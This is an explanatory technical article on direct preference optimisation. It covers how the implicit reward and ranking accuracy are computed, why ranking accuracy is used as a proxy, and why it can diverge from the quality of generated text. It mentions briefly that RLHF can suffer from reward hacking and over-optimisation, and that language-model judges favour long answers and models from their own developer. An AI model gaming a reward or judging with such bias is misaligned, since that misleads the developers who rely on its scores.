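# Ranking accuracy of the implicit reward in offline preference optimisation, and what it says about alignment quality

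## Preference pairs, implicit rewards and win rates

Preference optimisation trains a language model to favour the kind of answer that people, or a stand-in for people, judge to be better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text, and usually a round of supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of three methods used in post-training today, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, preference optimisation mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

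Many developers do preference optimisation offline, using a fixed set of comparisons between answers. The best-known offline method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the language model itself to score answers. The model's ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Whether a model with high ranking accuracy also writes better answers has to be tested separately.

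### Preference pairs and their labels

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one labelled "preferred", $y_w$, and the other "dispreferred", $y_l$. Either people or models can assign the labels. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a screening test to hire 40 contractors and had them rank the model's outputs. They noted that this aligns a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the labellers and the researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Instead of using human labels, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with PairRM, a small ranking model, and kept the highest-scoring as $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring as $y_l$.

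A label also doesn't show what proportion of people would have agreed with it. Most public data sets use a single rater or release only the majority verdict, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Agreement can be modest. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to compare summaries of forum posts. Two volunteers agreed 65% of the time when both summaries came from well-tuned models, and 87% of the time when one model was sampling at a setting that hurt its output.

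### The older route: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

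Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance of being preferred. The model cannot represent circular preferences, in which most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and it can represent a unanimous preference only by an infinite difference in reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this model in two stages. Developers first train an explicit reward model, a separate network that outputs a score for a response, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs. They then let the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores, typically with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The objective carries a penalty for straying from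 a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised model from which training started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the answers.

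RLHF worked well enough that others in the field followed it. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is also laborious, since PPO needs fresh samples throughout training and extra networks in memory. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls RLHF "fiddly" and lists reward hacking, mode collapse and over-optimisation among its documented failures. Over-optimisation means that further training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality falls.

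### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO starts from the same penalised objective and solves it on paper. Once the KL term is written out as an average, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the model's own responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

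The reward can now move inside the logarithm, where it becomes a factor $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ multiplying $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That product is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one over all responses. Adding the product up over all possible responses to the prompt gives a total, $Z(x)$, and dividing by that total gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

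The quantity to minimise, written in terms of $\pi^*$, is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each probability scaled up or down according to the reward. A smaller $\beta$ makes the scaling steeper.

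As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward sum now sits in a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What remains, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, is the implicit reward:

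$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y)$$

Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the response's probability under the model being trained, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, divided by its probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred response about 150 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the response's implicit reward is about 0.5. If training has made the dispreferred response about 150 times less probable, its implicit reward is about −0.5. The reward margin, which is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the dispreferred one's, is then about 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this margin corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater would choose the preferred response.

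Dropping the prompt-only term doesn't change the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function has a counterpart of this form with the same preferences and the same optimal model, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Comparing implicit rewards between prompts is much less meaningful, because a shift that applies equally to all responses to one prompt can't be detected from preference pairs. The implicit reward measures a change from the reference model, so it can rank two responses differently from their likelihoods under the trained model.

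### The DPO loss and its relatives

Putting the implicit reward where the explicit reward model's score used to stand gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the reward margin. Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling. The KL penalty enters the loss only through the reference model in the ratios, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

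The gradient of this loss raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, weighted by how wrong the current ordering is. If the model begins as a copy of the reference model, every implicit reward starts at zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Later, a pair in the wrong order by a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.88, and a pair in the right order by the same margin has a weight of 0.12. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, removing this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the dispreferred one loses probability faster.

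The weight shrinks but never reaches zero, which matters for data with one label per pair. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) considered a pair in which raters always choose the same response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference must then be infinite. The optimal model gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer works. True unanimity is rare, but if 80% of people prefer a response and the data set holds only a few votes, those votes may well be unanimous. They argue that RLHF suffers less from this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

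Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a squared loss that pulls the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed finite target. SLiC, as adapted to human feedback in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), uses a hinge loss that falls to zero once the log-probability of $y_w$ exceeds that of $y_l$ by a set amount, and adds a term that keeps the model close to its supervised starting point. SimPO replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, so it needs no reference model, and sets a target margin by which the preferred response should lead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, IPO and a reference-based form of SLiC as one family, whose members differ only in the convex function they apply to the reward margin.

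All of these methods can train on offline data, a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. PPO uses on-policy data, which the model being trained (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) has just produced. The original DPO recipe falls between the two because it draws its pairs from the reference model, so they initially resemble what the model being trained would write. Meng and colleagues describe their own regenerated pairs as "closer to" on-policy. Many developers instead reuse public data sets whose responses came from other models. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on summaries from other systems, the loss fell as expected, but the model's outputs kept getting longer and did not settle. Training on ranked samples from their own supervised model converged reliably. They suspected that the unfamiliar text was responsible but did not isolate the cause.

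### Judging what a model writes

Researchers usually measure instruction-following by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's own responses to those of a fixed baseline. Human judges are the gold standard, but they are expensive, and the make-up of the worker pool can bias the result. Most published win rates therefore come from a language model acting as judge.

AlpacaEval is the most common such test in this literature. Its developers validated it against 20,000 human annotations, according to *RainbowPO* (2024). In AlpacaEval 2, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, and for each instruction it gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model as good as the baseline scores 50%.

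This judge is biased towards long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they used a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the judge would have preferred had the answers been equally long. The correction changed the two win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. It also lowered the win rate of one DPO-trained model,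 whose answers were more than a quarter longer than the baseline's, from 34.9% to 30.0%.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder prompts filtered from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the positions swapped, because judges tend to favour one position. The standard version doesn't correct for length or style. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, and an optional adjustment for length and formatting removed the gain.

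Judges also favour models from their own developer. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's lower. The effect on rankings may be small, since Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on five models and got the same order each time, although the scores varied considerably. The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation study, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt included concision as a criterion, but only 47% when asked just which summary was better, which would have reversed the human verdict. A win rate is therefore also a proxy, and differences of a few points between similar models deserve some suspicion, especially when length isn't controlled for.

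Win rate is measured on text the model produced, while ranking accuracy is measured on text supplied to it. Chen and colleagues call the first an on-policy metric and the second an off-policy one, and the two can differ greatly. A model that gives each token of a 200-token preferred response a probability of 0.6 gives the whole response a probability below one in $10^{44}$. Training can multiply that probability by a thousand and divide the rejected response's by a thousand. The implicit reward then ranks the pair correctly, but the model is still practically certain never to write either response.

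## How ranking accuracy is computed and why it is used as a proxy

Ranking accuracy treats the trained model as a classifier that has to pick the preferred response out of each pair. For a data set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ preference pairs, it equals

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) > \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing at random would score 50%. Many papers call the same number "reward accuracy".

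### From token probabilities to a percentage

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. To score a pair, an evaluator runs the prompt and the preferred response through the trained model and sums the log-probabilities of the response tokens, leaving out those of the prompt. The evaluator does the same for the dispreferred response, then repeats both steps with the reference model. Subtracting the reference model's total from the trained model's and multiplying by $\beta$ gives each response's implicit reward. The pair counts as correct if the preferred response has the higher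 reward.

Multiplying both rewards by the same positive $\beta$ can't change which is larger, so an outsider can audit a released model without knowing the $\beta$ its developers used. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, compared the log-ratios without $\beta$ when they tested DPO-trained models on RewardBench, their benchmark for reward models. However, they could grade a DPO model only when its reference model was available. *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, has the same requirement.

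### Ordering by likelihood instead

Likelihood ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \geq \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, without reference to a second model. Chen and colleagues used this version in their 2024 study and called it "ranking accuracy", which has since caused some confusion. They preferred it because users receive text sampled from $\pi_\theta$, not from its ratio to the reference model.

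A single equation connects the two orderings:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{\beta} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the last term is zero and the orderings agree. If it gives the preferred response a higher probability, a correct ordering by implicit reward guarantees a correct ordering by likelihood. If it gives the dispreferred response a higher probability, the ordering by implicit reward can be correct while the ordering by likelihood is still wrong, and it stays wrong until training has closed the gap between the two probabilities.

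Longer responses tend to have lower likelihoods because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. This complicates comparisons of likelihood, since preferred responses are usually longer. Dividing each log-probability by the response's token count removes most of this effect. Chen and colleagues reported accuracies with and without this normalisation, but noted that it is unclear how one would sample from a length-normalised likelihood, so a correct ordering by that measure may mean little in practice. Models trained with SimPO are different, because SimPO uses the length-normalised log-probability as its reward.

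### A worked pair

Take a pair in which the preferred response has 60 tokens and the dispreferred one 40, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −120 | −100 | wrong |
| Log-probability, trained model | −118 | −104 | wrong |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.4 | correct |
| Log-probability per token, trained model | −1.97 | −2.60 | correct |

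The preferred response's implicit reward is 0.1 × (−118 + 120) = 0.2, and the dispreferred one's is 0.1 × (−104 + 100) = −0.4. The reward margin is 0.6, so the pair counts as correctly ranked. Training has narrowed the gap in log-probability from 20 to 14, but the dispreferred response is still about 1.2 million times as probable as the preferred one. The per-token ordering is correct, but it was already correct before training, when the per-token log-probabilities under the reference model were −2.00 and −2.50.

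If raters had preferred the 40-token response, every entry in the last column would flip. The implicit reward would then misrank a pair that the model's likelihood ranks correctly.

Published work sometimes conflates these quantities. In *AMaPO*, a variant of SimPO with a margin that adapts to each pair, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) attribute the success of offline methods to the ranking accuracy of the "implicit reward model", but define ranking accuracy by likelihood. They say that for most DPO-style methods, a positive score under the method's own formula is equivalent to a correct ordering by likelihood. This equivalence fails for any method that divides by length, including theirs. In the pair above, the length-normalised score is positive but the likelihood ordering is wrong. Comparing accuracies between papers therefore requires checking which formula each one uses.

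### What a training log records

Most practitioners encounter ranking accuracy as a plotted metric. In TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, it is called `rewards/accuracies`. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* defines it as the proportion of examples in which the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. TRL records it during both training and evaluation. The reference model is the model from before DPO began, unless the developer supplies another.

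The same log contains the average implicit reward of the chosen and rejected responses, the average margin between them, and the average log-probability of each under the trained model. The average log-probabilities show whether preferred responses are becoming more or less probable, but likelihood ranking accuracy requires comparing the two responses in each pair, and the documentation lists no such metric. The log also includes `mean_token_accuracy`, which is the share of tokens in the chosen response that match the model's top prediction and doesn't measure ranking. TRL also offers a length-normalised loss, but the documented formula for the logged reward doesn't divide by length, so under that loss the logged accuracy may not track what training is optimising.

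Ties matter at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* used a strict "greater than" comparison, which gives an accuracy of 0% at the first step. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give half credit for ties, so accuracy starts at 50%. Chen and colleagues' "greater than or equal to", if applied to implicit rewards, would make it 100%. Rounding differences may break some of these ties in practice, and the first update breaks nearly all of them. If accuracy jumps from zero to above 50% within a few steps, the jump is therefore mostly due to ties breaking.

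Ranking accuracy can also depend on whether the model has seen the pairs before. TRL scores each training batch while computing the loss, before the model learns from that batch, so the training curve measures accuracy on new pairs during the first pass through the data. From the second pass on, memorisation can raise the curve. Razin and colleagues define accuracy on unseen pairs for this reason, and held-out accuracy is the safer figure to quote. Chen and colleagues used test splits where they existed, but some popular data sets have only a training split.

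### Noise, extra responses and sampling error

Wrong labels put a ceiling on the score. Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random and the model orders a fraction $a$ of pairs as they truly should be. The measured accuracy is then

$$a(1-\epsilon) + (1-a)\epsilon$$

If 30% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model scores 70% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 66%. Lambert and colleagues cite similar ceilings of 60–70% for some older test sets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and OpenAI's summarisation data, where annotators' frequent disagreement limits accuracy. For RewardBench, they chose pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug or a factual error. An accuracy of 65% can therefore be close to the best possible on one data set and poor on another.

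Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. If raters favour long answers, a model that has learned little except to favour length will score well, and the formula above does not reveal this. Accuracy also depends on which responses developers pair. Pairing the best of five responses with the worst, as Meng and colleagues did, should produce easier comparisons than pairing neighbours in the ranking.

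Human raters also produce ties, and Chen and colleagues count a tied pair as correct if the model's probabilities for the two responses differ by less than 0.01. Taken literally, this rule would count every tied pair of long responses as correct, since both probabilities are practically zero. But adding the tied pairs lowered the reported likelihood accuracies by five to six points on AlpacaFarm, a data set with several human votes per pair, so their code probably compared log-probabilities instead.

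Some data sets rank more than two responses to each prompt, such as UltraFeedback, a common source of training pairs labelled by GPT-4, which has four. Chen and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if the model reproduced the whole order. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so chance is about 4%, and a score that would be very low for pairwise accuracy may be no worse than guessing. Other measures give partial credit, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports several of them alongside AlpacaEval win rates. If a model swaps two neighbours in an order of four, exact match is zero, pairwise accuracy is 83%, and Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlations are 0.67 and 0.80. In *RMGAP*, one explicit reward model chose correctly in 70% of pairs but picked the best of several responses only 49% of the time.

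Measured accuracy is also subject to sampling error. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 60% accuracy, this is about 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 pairs, the number Chen and colleagues drew from each data set, and about 3 points for 256 pairs. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. For a single training batch of 64 pairs, the standard error is about 6 points, which explains much of the fluctuation in training curves.

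Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than using separate samples, because pairs that both models rank correctly or both rank incorrectly cancel out. If exactly one of the two models is right on 100 of 1,000 pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. With separate samples of 1,000 pairs, it would be about 2.2 points.

Software can also add errors. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a newsletter post, describes a reward model that scored 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% on the same data at batch sizes of one, two and three. The investigation found the wrong chat template (the markup that separates the user's text from the model's) and a tokenizer that cut off the ends of some responses. Even after repairs, a stronger model's score changed from 76.4% to 77.6% as the batch size rose from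 1 to 20. According to the post, an error of 1–3% is unavoidable for most results, and models with small margins are the most sensitive.

Those were explicit reward models. Implicit rewards are probably at least as vulnerable, because each is a small difference between two large sums. In the worked pair, the preferred response's reward comes from a change of 2 in a total of 120, and a consistent error of 0.03 per token would almost cancel it.

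### Why researchers use it as a proxy

The most obvious advantage of ranking accuracy is that it takes little compute. DPO training already calculates the log-probabilities it requires, so measuring it on the training pairs adds almost no computation. Held-out pairs also take little compute, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing response at once but has to generate a new response token by token. An AlpacaEval 2 win rate requires a new response and a judge's verdict for every instruction, and tracking it during training means repeating this for every checkpoint. Deng and colleagues call win rate "costly and ill-suited for tracking training dynamics" and choose ranking accuracy for that reason.

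Win rates also vary with the sampling settings and the judge. *MixDPO* (2026) supplements them with what it calls a deterministic measure, the "preference margin", which is the difference in log-probability between the two responses, on 425 held-out examples per data set. The margin is computed from the trained model alone, so it corresponds to the likelihood ordering. Comparing directly with human labels also avoids the biases of a language-model judge, although the labels may have their own.

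A second reason lies in the DPO loss, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a binary classification objective. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin. At $m = 0$ it equals $\log 2$, about 0.693, and it is below that value exactly when the implicit reward orders the pair correctly. Every misranked pair therefore contributes at least 0.693 to the average loss $\bar{L}$, which gives a guarantee:

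$$\text{share of pairs misranked} \leq \frac{\bar{L}}{\log 2}$$

An average loss of 0.2 means that at least 71% of the pairs are in the right order. At an average loss of 0.6, the guarantee drops to 13%, which is too low to be useful, although the actual accuracy may be much higher. Accuracy does not determine the loss either. The loss can keep falling as margins widen on pairs that are already correct, with no change in accuracy, and it can rise because a few pairs are badly wrong. Still, a percentage of correct pairs is easier to interpret than an average logarithm, and it is the natural metric for a classifier.

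Researchers also use ranking accuracy to grade explicit reward models. RewardBench has roughly 3,000 pairs covering chat, trick instructions, safety and reasoning, and a model earns a point whenever it scores the answer verified as better higher than the other. Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models and ranked DPO-trained models on the same leaderboard as explicit reward models. Grading a DPO model this way seems reasonable if it contains a reward function, but unlike an explicit reward model, it is trained to write text rather than score it. Even for explicit reward models, Lambert and colleagues called establishing a link between benchmark accuracy and usefulness in RLHF a "crucial next step".

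Researchers differ on how much to rely on the proxy. Deng and colleagues call ranking accuracy the "paramount determinant" of whether DPO-style methods succeed. Chen and colleagues say they don't advocate it as a measure of model quality. They studied it because it had motivated the design of many preference-learning algorithms and they regarded it as what DPO optimises.

### From ranking pairs to writing good answers

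Treating high ranking accuracy as a sign of good answers requires several assumptions. The labels must reflect quality, the test prompts must resemble users' requests, and the test responses must resemble the model's own. A model may correctly rank two answers from other systems but be unable to usefully rank the answers it would produce itself.

The ordering by implicit reward must also carry over to likelihood, since likelihood determines what the model writes. The worked pair shows how this can fail, and better training might not fix it. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the 60-token response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is then $\log 4$, about 1.39, and dividing by $\beta = 0.1$ gives a shift of 13.9 in the log-probability gap. The reference model favoured the dispreferred response by 20, so even a model that optimised the objective perfectly would still make that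 response several hundred times as probable as the preferred one.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) says DPO's derivation has a hidden assumption that when the implicit reward ranks a pair correctly, the model also gives the preferred response a higher probability. That seems too strong, because the derivation uses only differences in reward and holds whichever response is more probable. But anyone who treats a correct implicit reward as evidence about what the model will say does need the assumption.

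Even if the likelihood ordering is also correct, it covers only two of an enormous number of possible responses. If training had moved the log-probabilities in the worked pair to −130 and −145, both orderings would be correct, yet the preferred response would be about 22,000 times less probable than before. The lost probability would have gone to other responses, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure whether those are better or worse. This case is plausible, since Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing dispreferred responses rather than by making preferred ones more likely.

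In an extreme example from 2025, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on prompts that each described a graph, a set of points with some joined by lines. The preferred response listed the points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route along the lines that visits every point once. The dispreferred response listed them in an order that didn't. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The implicit reward ranked every training pair and 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than an explicit reward model did. However, the same model never generated a correct route, even for the graphs in its training data.

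They also proved that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. A very small probability can therefore stay very small. This is much less of a problem in ordinary chat, where a fine-tuned model can already write passable answers to most requests and training only has to shift the balance among them. The experiment shows that accurate ranking does not guarantee the ability to write correct answers, but it leaves open how closely the two are correlated in everyday instruction-following.

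Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested the hypothesis that offline-trained models give better answers as they become more accurate at classifying preference pairs. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, classification accuracy had little correlation with the quality of the generated answers. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that likelihood ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model stayed close to its reference model, but moved in opposite directions once it was further away.

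## What theory says about ranking accuracy and the quality of generated text

If training reached the exact optimum of the DPO objective, the model would write better answers on average than the one it started from. The optimum $\pi^*$ maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The reference model is itself a candidate for this maximum, and its divergence from itself is zero, so

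$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[r(x,y)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In practice, training uses a finite set of pairs and stops well short of the optimum, so a model can rank its training pairs correctly without the guarantee above applying to it.

### The ranking of a perfectly trained model

Chen and colleagues worked out in 2024 what the exact optimum does to a single pair. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$. Averaged over raters, the DPO loss on the pair is $-\alpha\log\sigma(m) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin. This is smallest when $\sigma(m) = \alpha$, which means that the optimal margin is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Dividing by $\beta$ and adding the reference model's own gap gives the gap in log-probability under the optimal model:

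$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The result holds for RLHF as well as DPO, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the training data contain the true value of $\alpha$, and the network is flexible enough to reach the optimum.

In the worked pair from earlier, the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 20 in log-probability, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If 90% of raters prefer $y_w$, the optimum shifts the gap by $10 \times \ln 9 \approx 22$, which makes the preferred response about seven times as probable as the other. If only 60% prefer it, the shift is about 4, and the dispreferred response remains about eight million times as probable. The optimum makes the preferred response more probable only if more than 88% of raters prefer it.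 The trained model has a reward margin of 0.6, which corresponds to 65% of raters. For a pair with 60% support, that margin would already exceed the optimum, even though the model still gives the dispreferred response the higher likelihood.

Applying the formula to every pair in a data set gives what Chen and colleagues call the idealised ranking accuracy. Write $c$ for the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of the dispreferred response. The ideal is then the share of pairs for which

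$$\alpha > \sigma(\beta c)$$

This ideal applies to likelihood ranking accuracy. For the implicit reward, the ideal is 100% whenever the labels match the majority, because the optimal margin is positive for any $\alpha$ above one half. A model can therefore reach the optimum of the objective with a likelihood accuracy below 100%. If the implicit-reward accuracy on the training pairs is below 100%, some labels are wrong or training has not reached the optimum.

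Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm for four released models over a range of $\beta$. It ranged from 67% to 100% for Gemma-7B-IT and from about 90% to 100% for the other three, and all four models scored far below it. The calculation needs $\alpha$, which they had to estimate from a few votes per pair. A unanimous vote gives an estimate of 1 and an infinite shift, so they replaced it with a number slightly below 1. The calculated ideal is probably too high, because a few votes can be unanimous even when people are fairly divided over a pair.

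### How far the loss has to fall

Chen and colleagues also asked how much training a wrongly ordered pair needs. The likelihood order becomes correct once the reward margin reaches $\beta c$. Since the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, this happens exactly when the loss falls to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

For the worked pair, the threshold is 0.127. The loss starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.437 at a margin of 0.6. At that point a training log would show falling loss and a correct ranking by the implicit reward, but the gap in log-probability has closed by only 6 of the required 20.

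The threshold drops quickly as the reference model's error grows. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Reference model's gap in favour of the dispreferred response | Loss at which the likelihood order becomes correct | Share of raters above which the optimum corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.474 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 99.995% |

A gap of 50 is not unusual. In the worked pair, each token lowers the log-probability by about 2, so 25 extra tokens in the preferred response would produce that gap. The gradient also shrinks as the margin grows, and a pair has less than one hundredth of its maximum weight once its margin reaches 5. In practice, DPO reverses few of the reference model's wrong rankings before it starts to overfit.

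Because $c$ depends only on the reference model, developers can find the hard pairs before training. Chen and colleagues found that the hard pairs were much longer than the easy ones, and that the easy pairs tended to have less ambiguous labels. Lowering $\beta$ brings the threshold closer to 0.693, but it doesn't reduce how much the log-probability gap must change, which is still 20 in the worked pair.

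IPO can leave the likelihood order wrong even when training is perfect. It trains the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target of $1/(2\tau)$, where the developer sets $\tau$, so $\tau = 0.1$ gives a target of 5. With that target, a model with zero IPO loss on the worked pair would rank it correctly by implicit reward but still give the dispreferred response a log-probability 15 higher than the preferred one. Chen and colleagues suggest setting a separate target for each pair, based on the reference model's gap.

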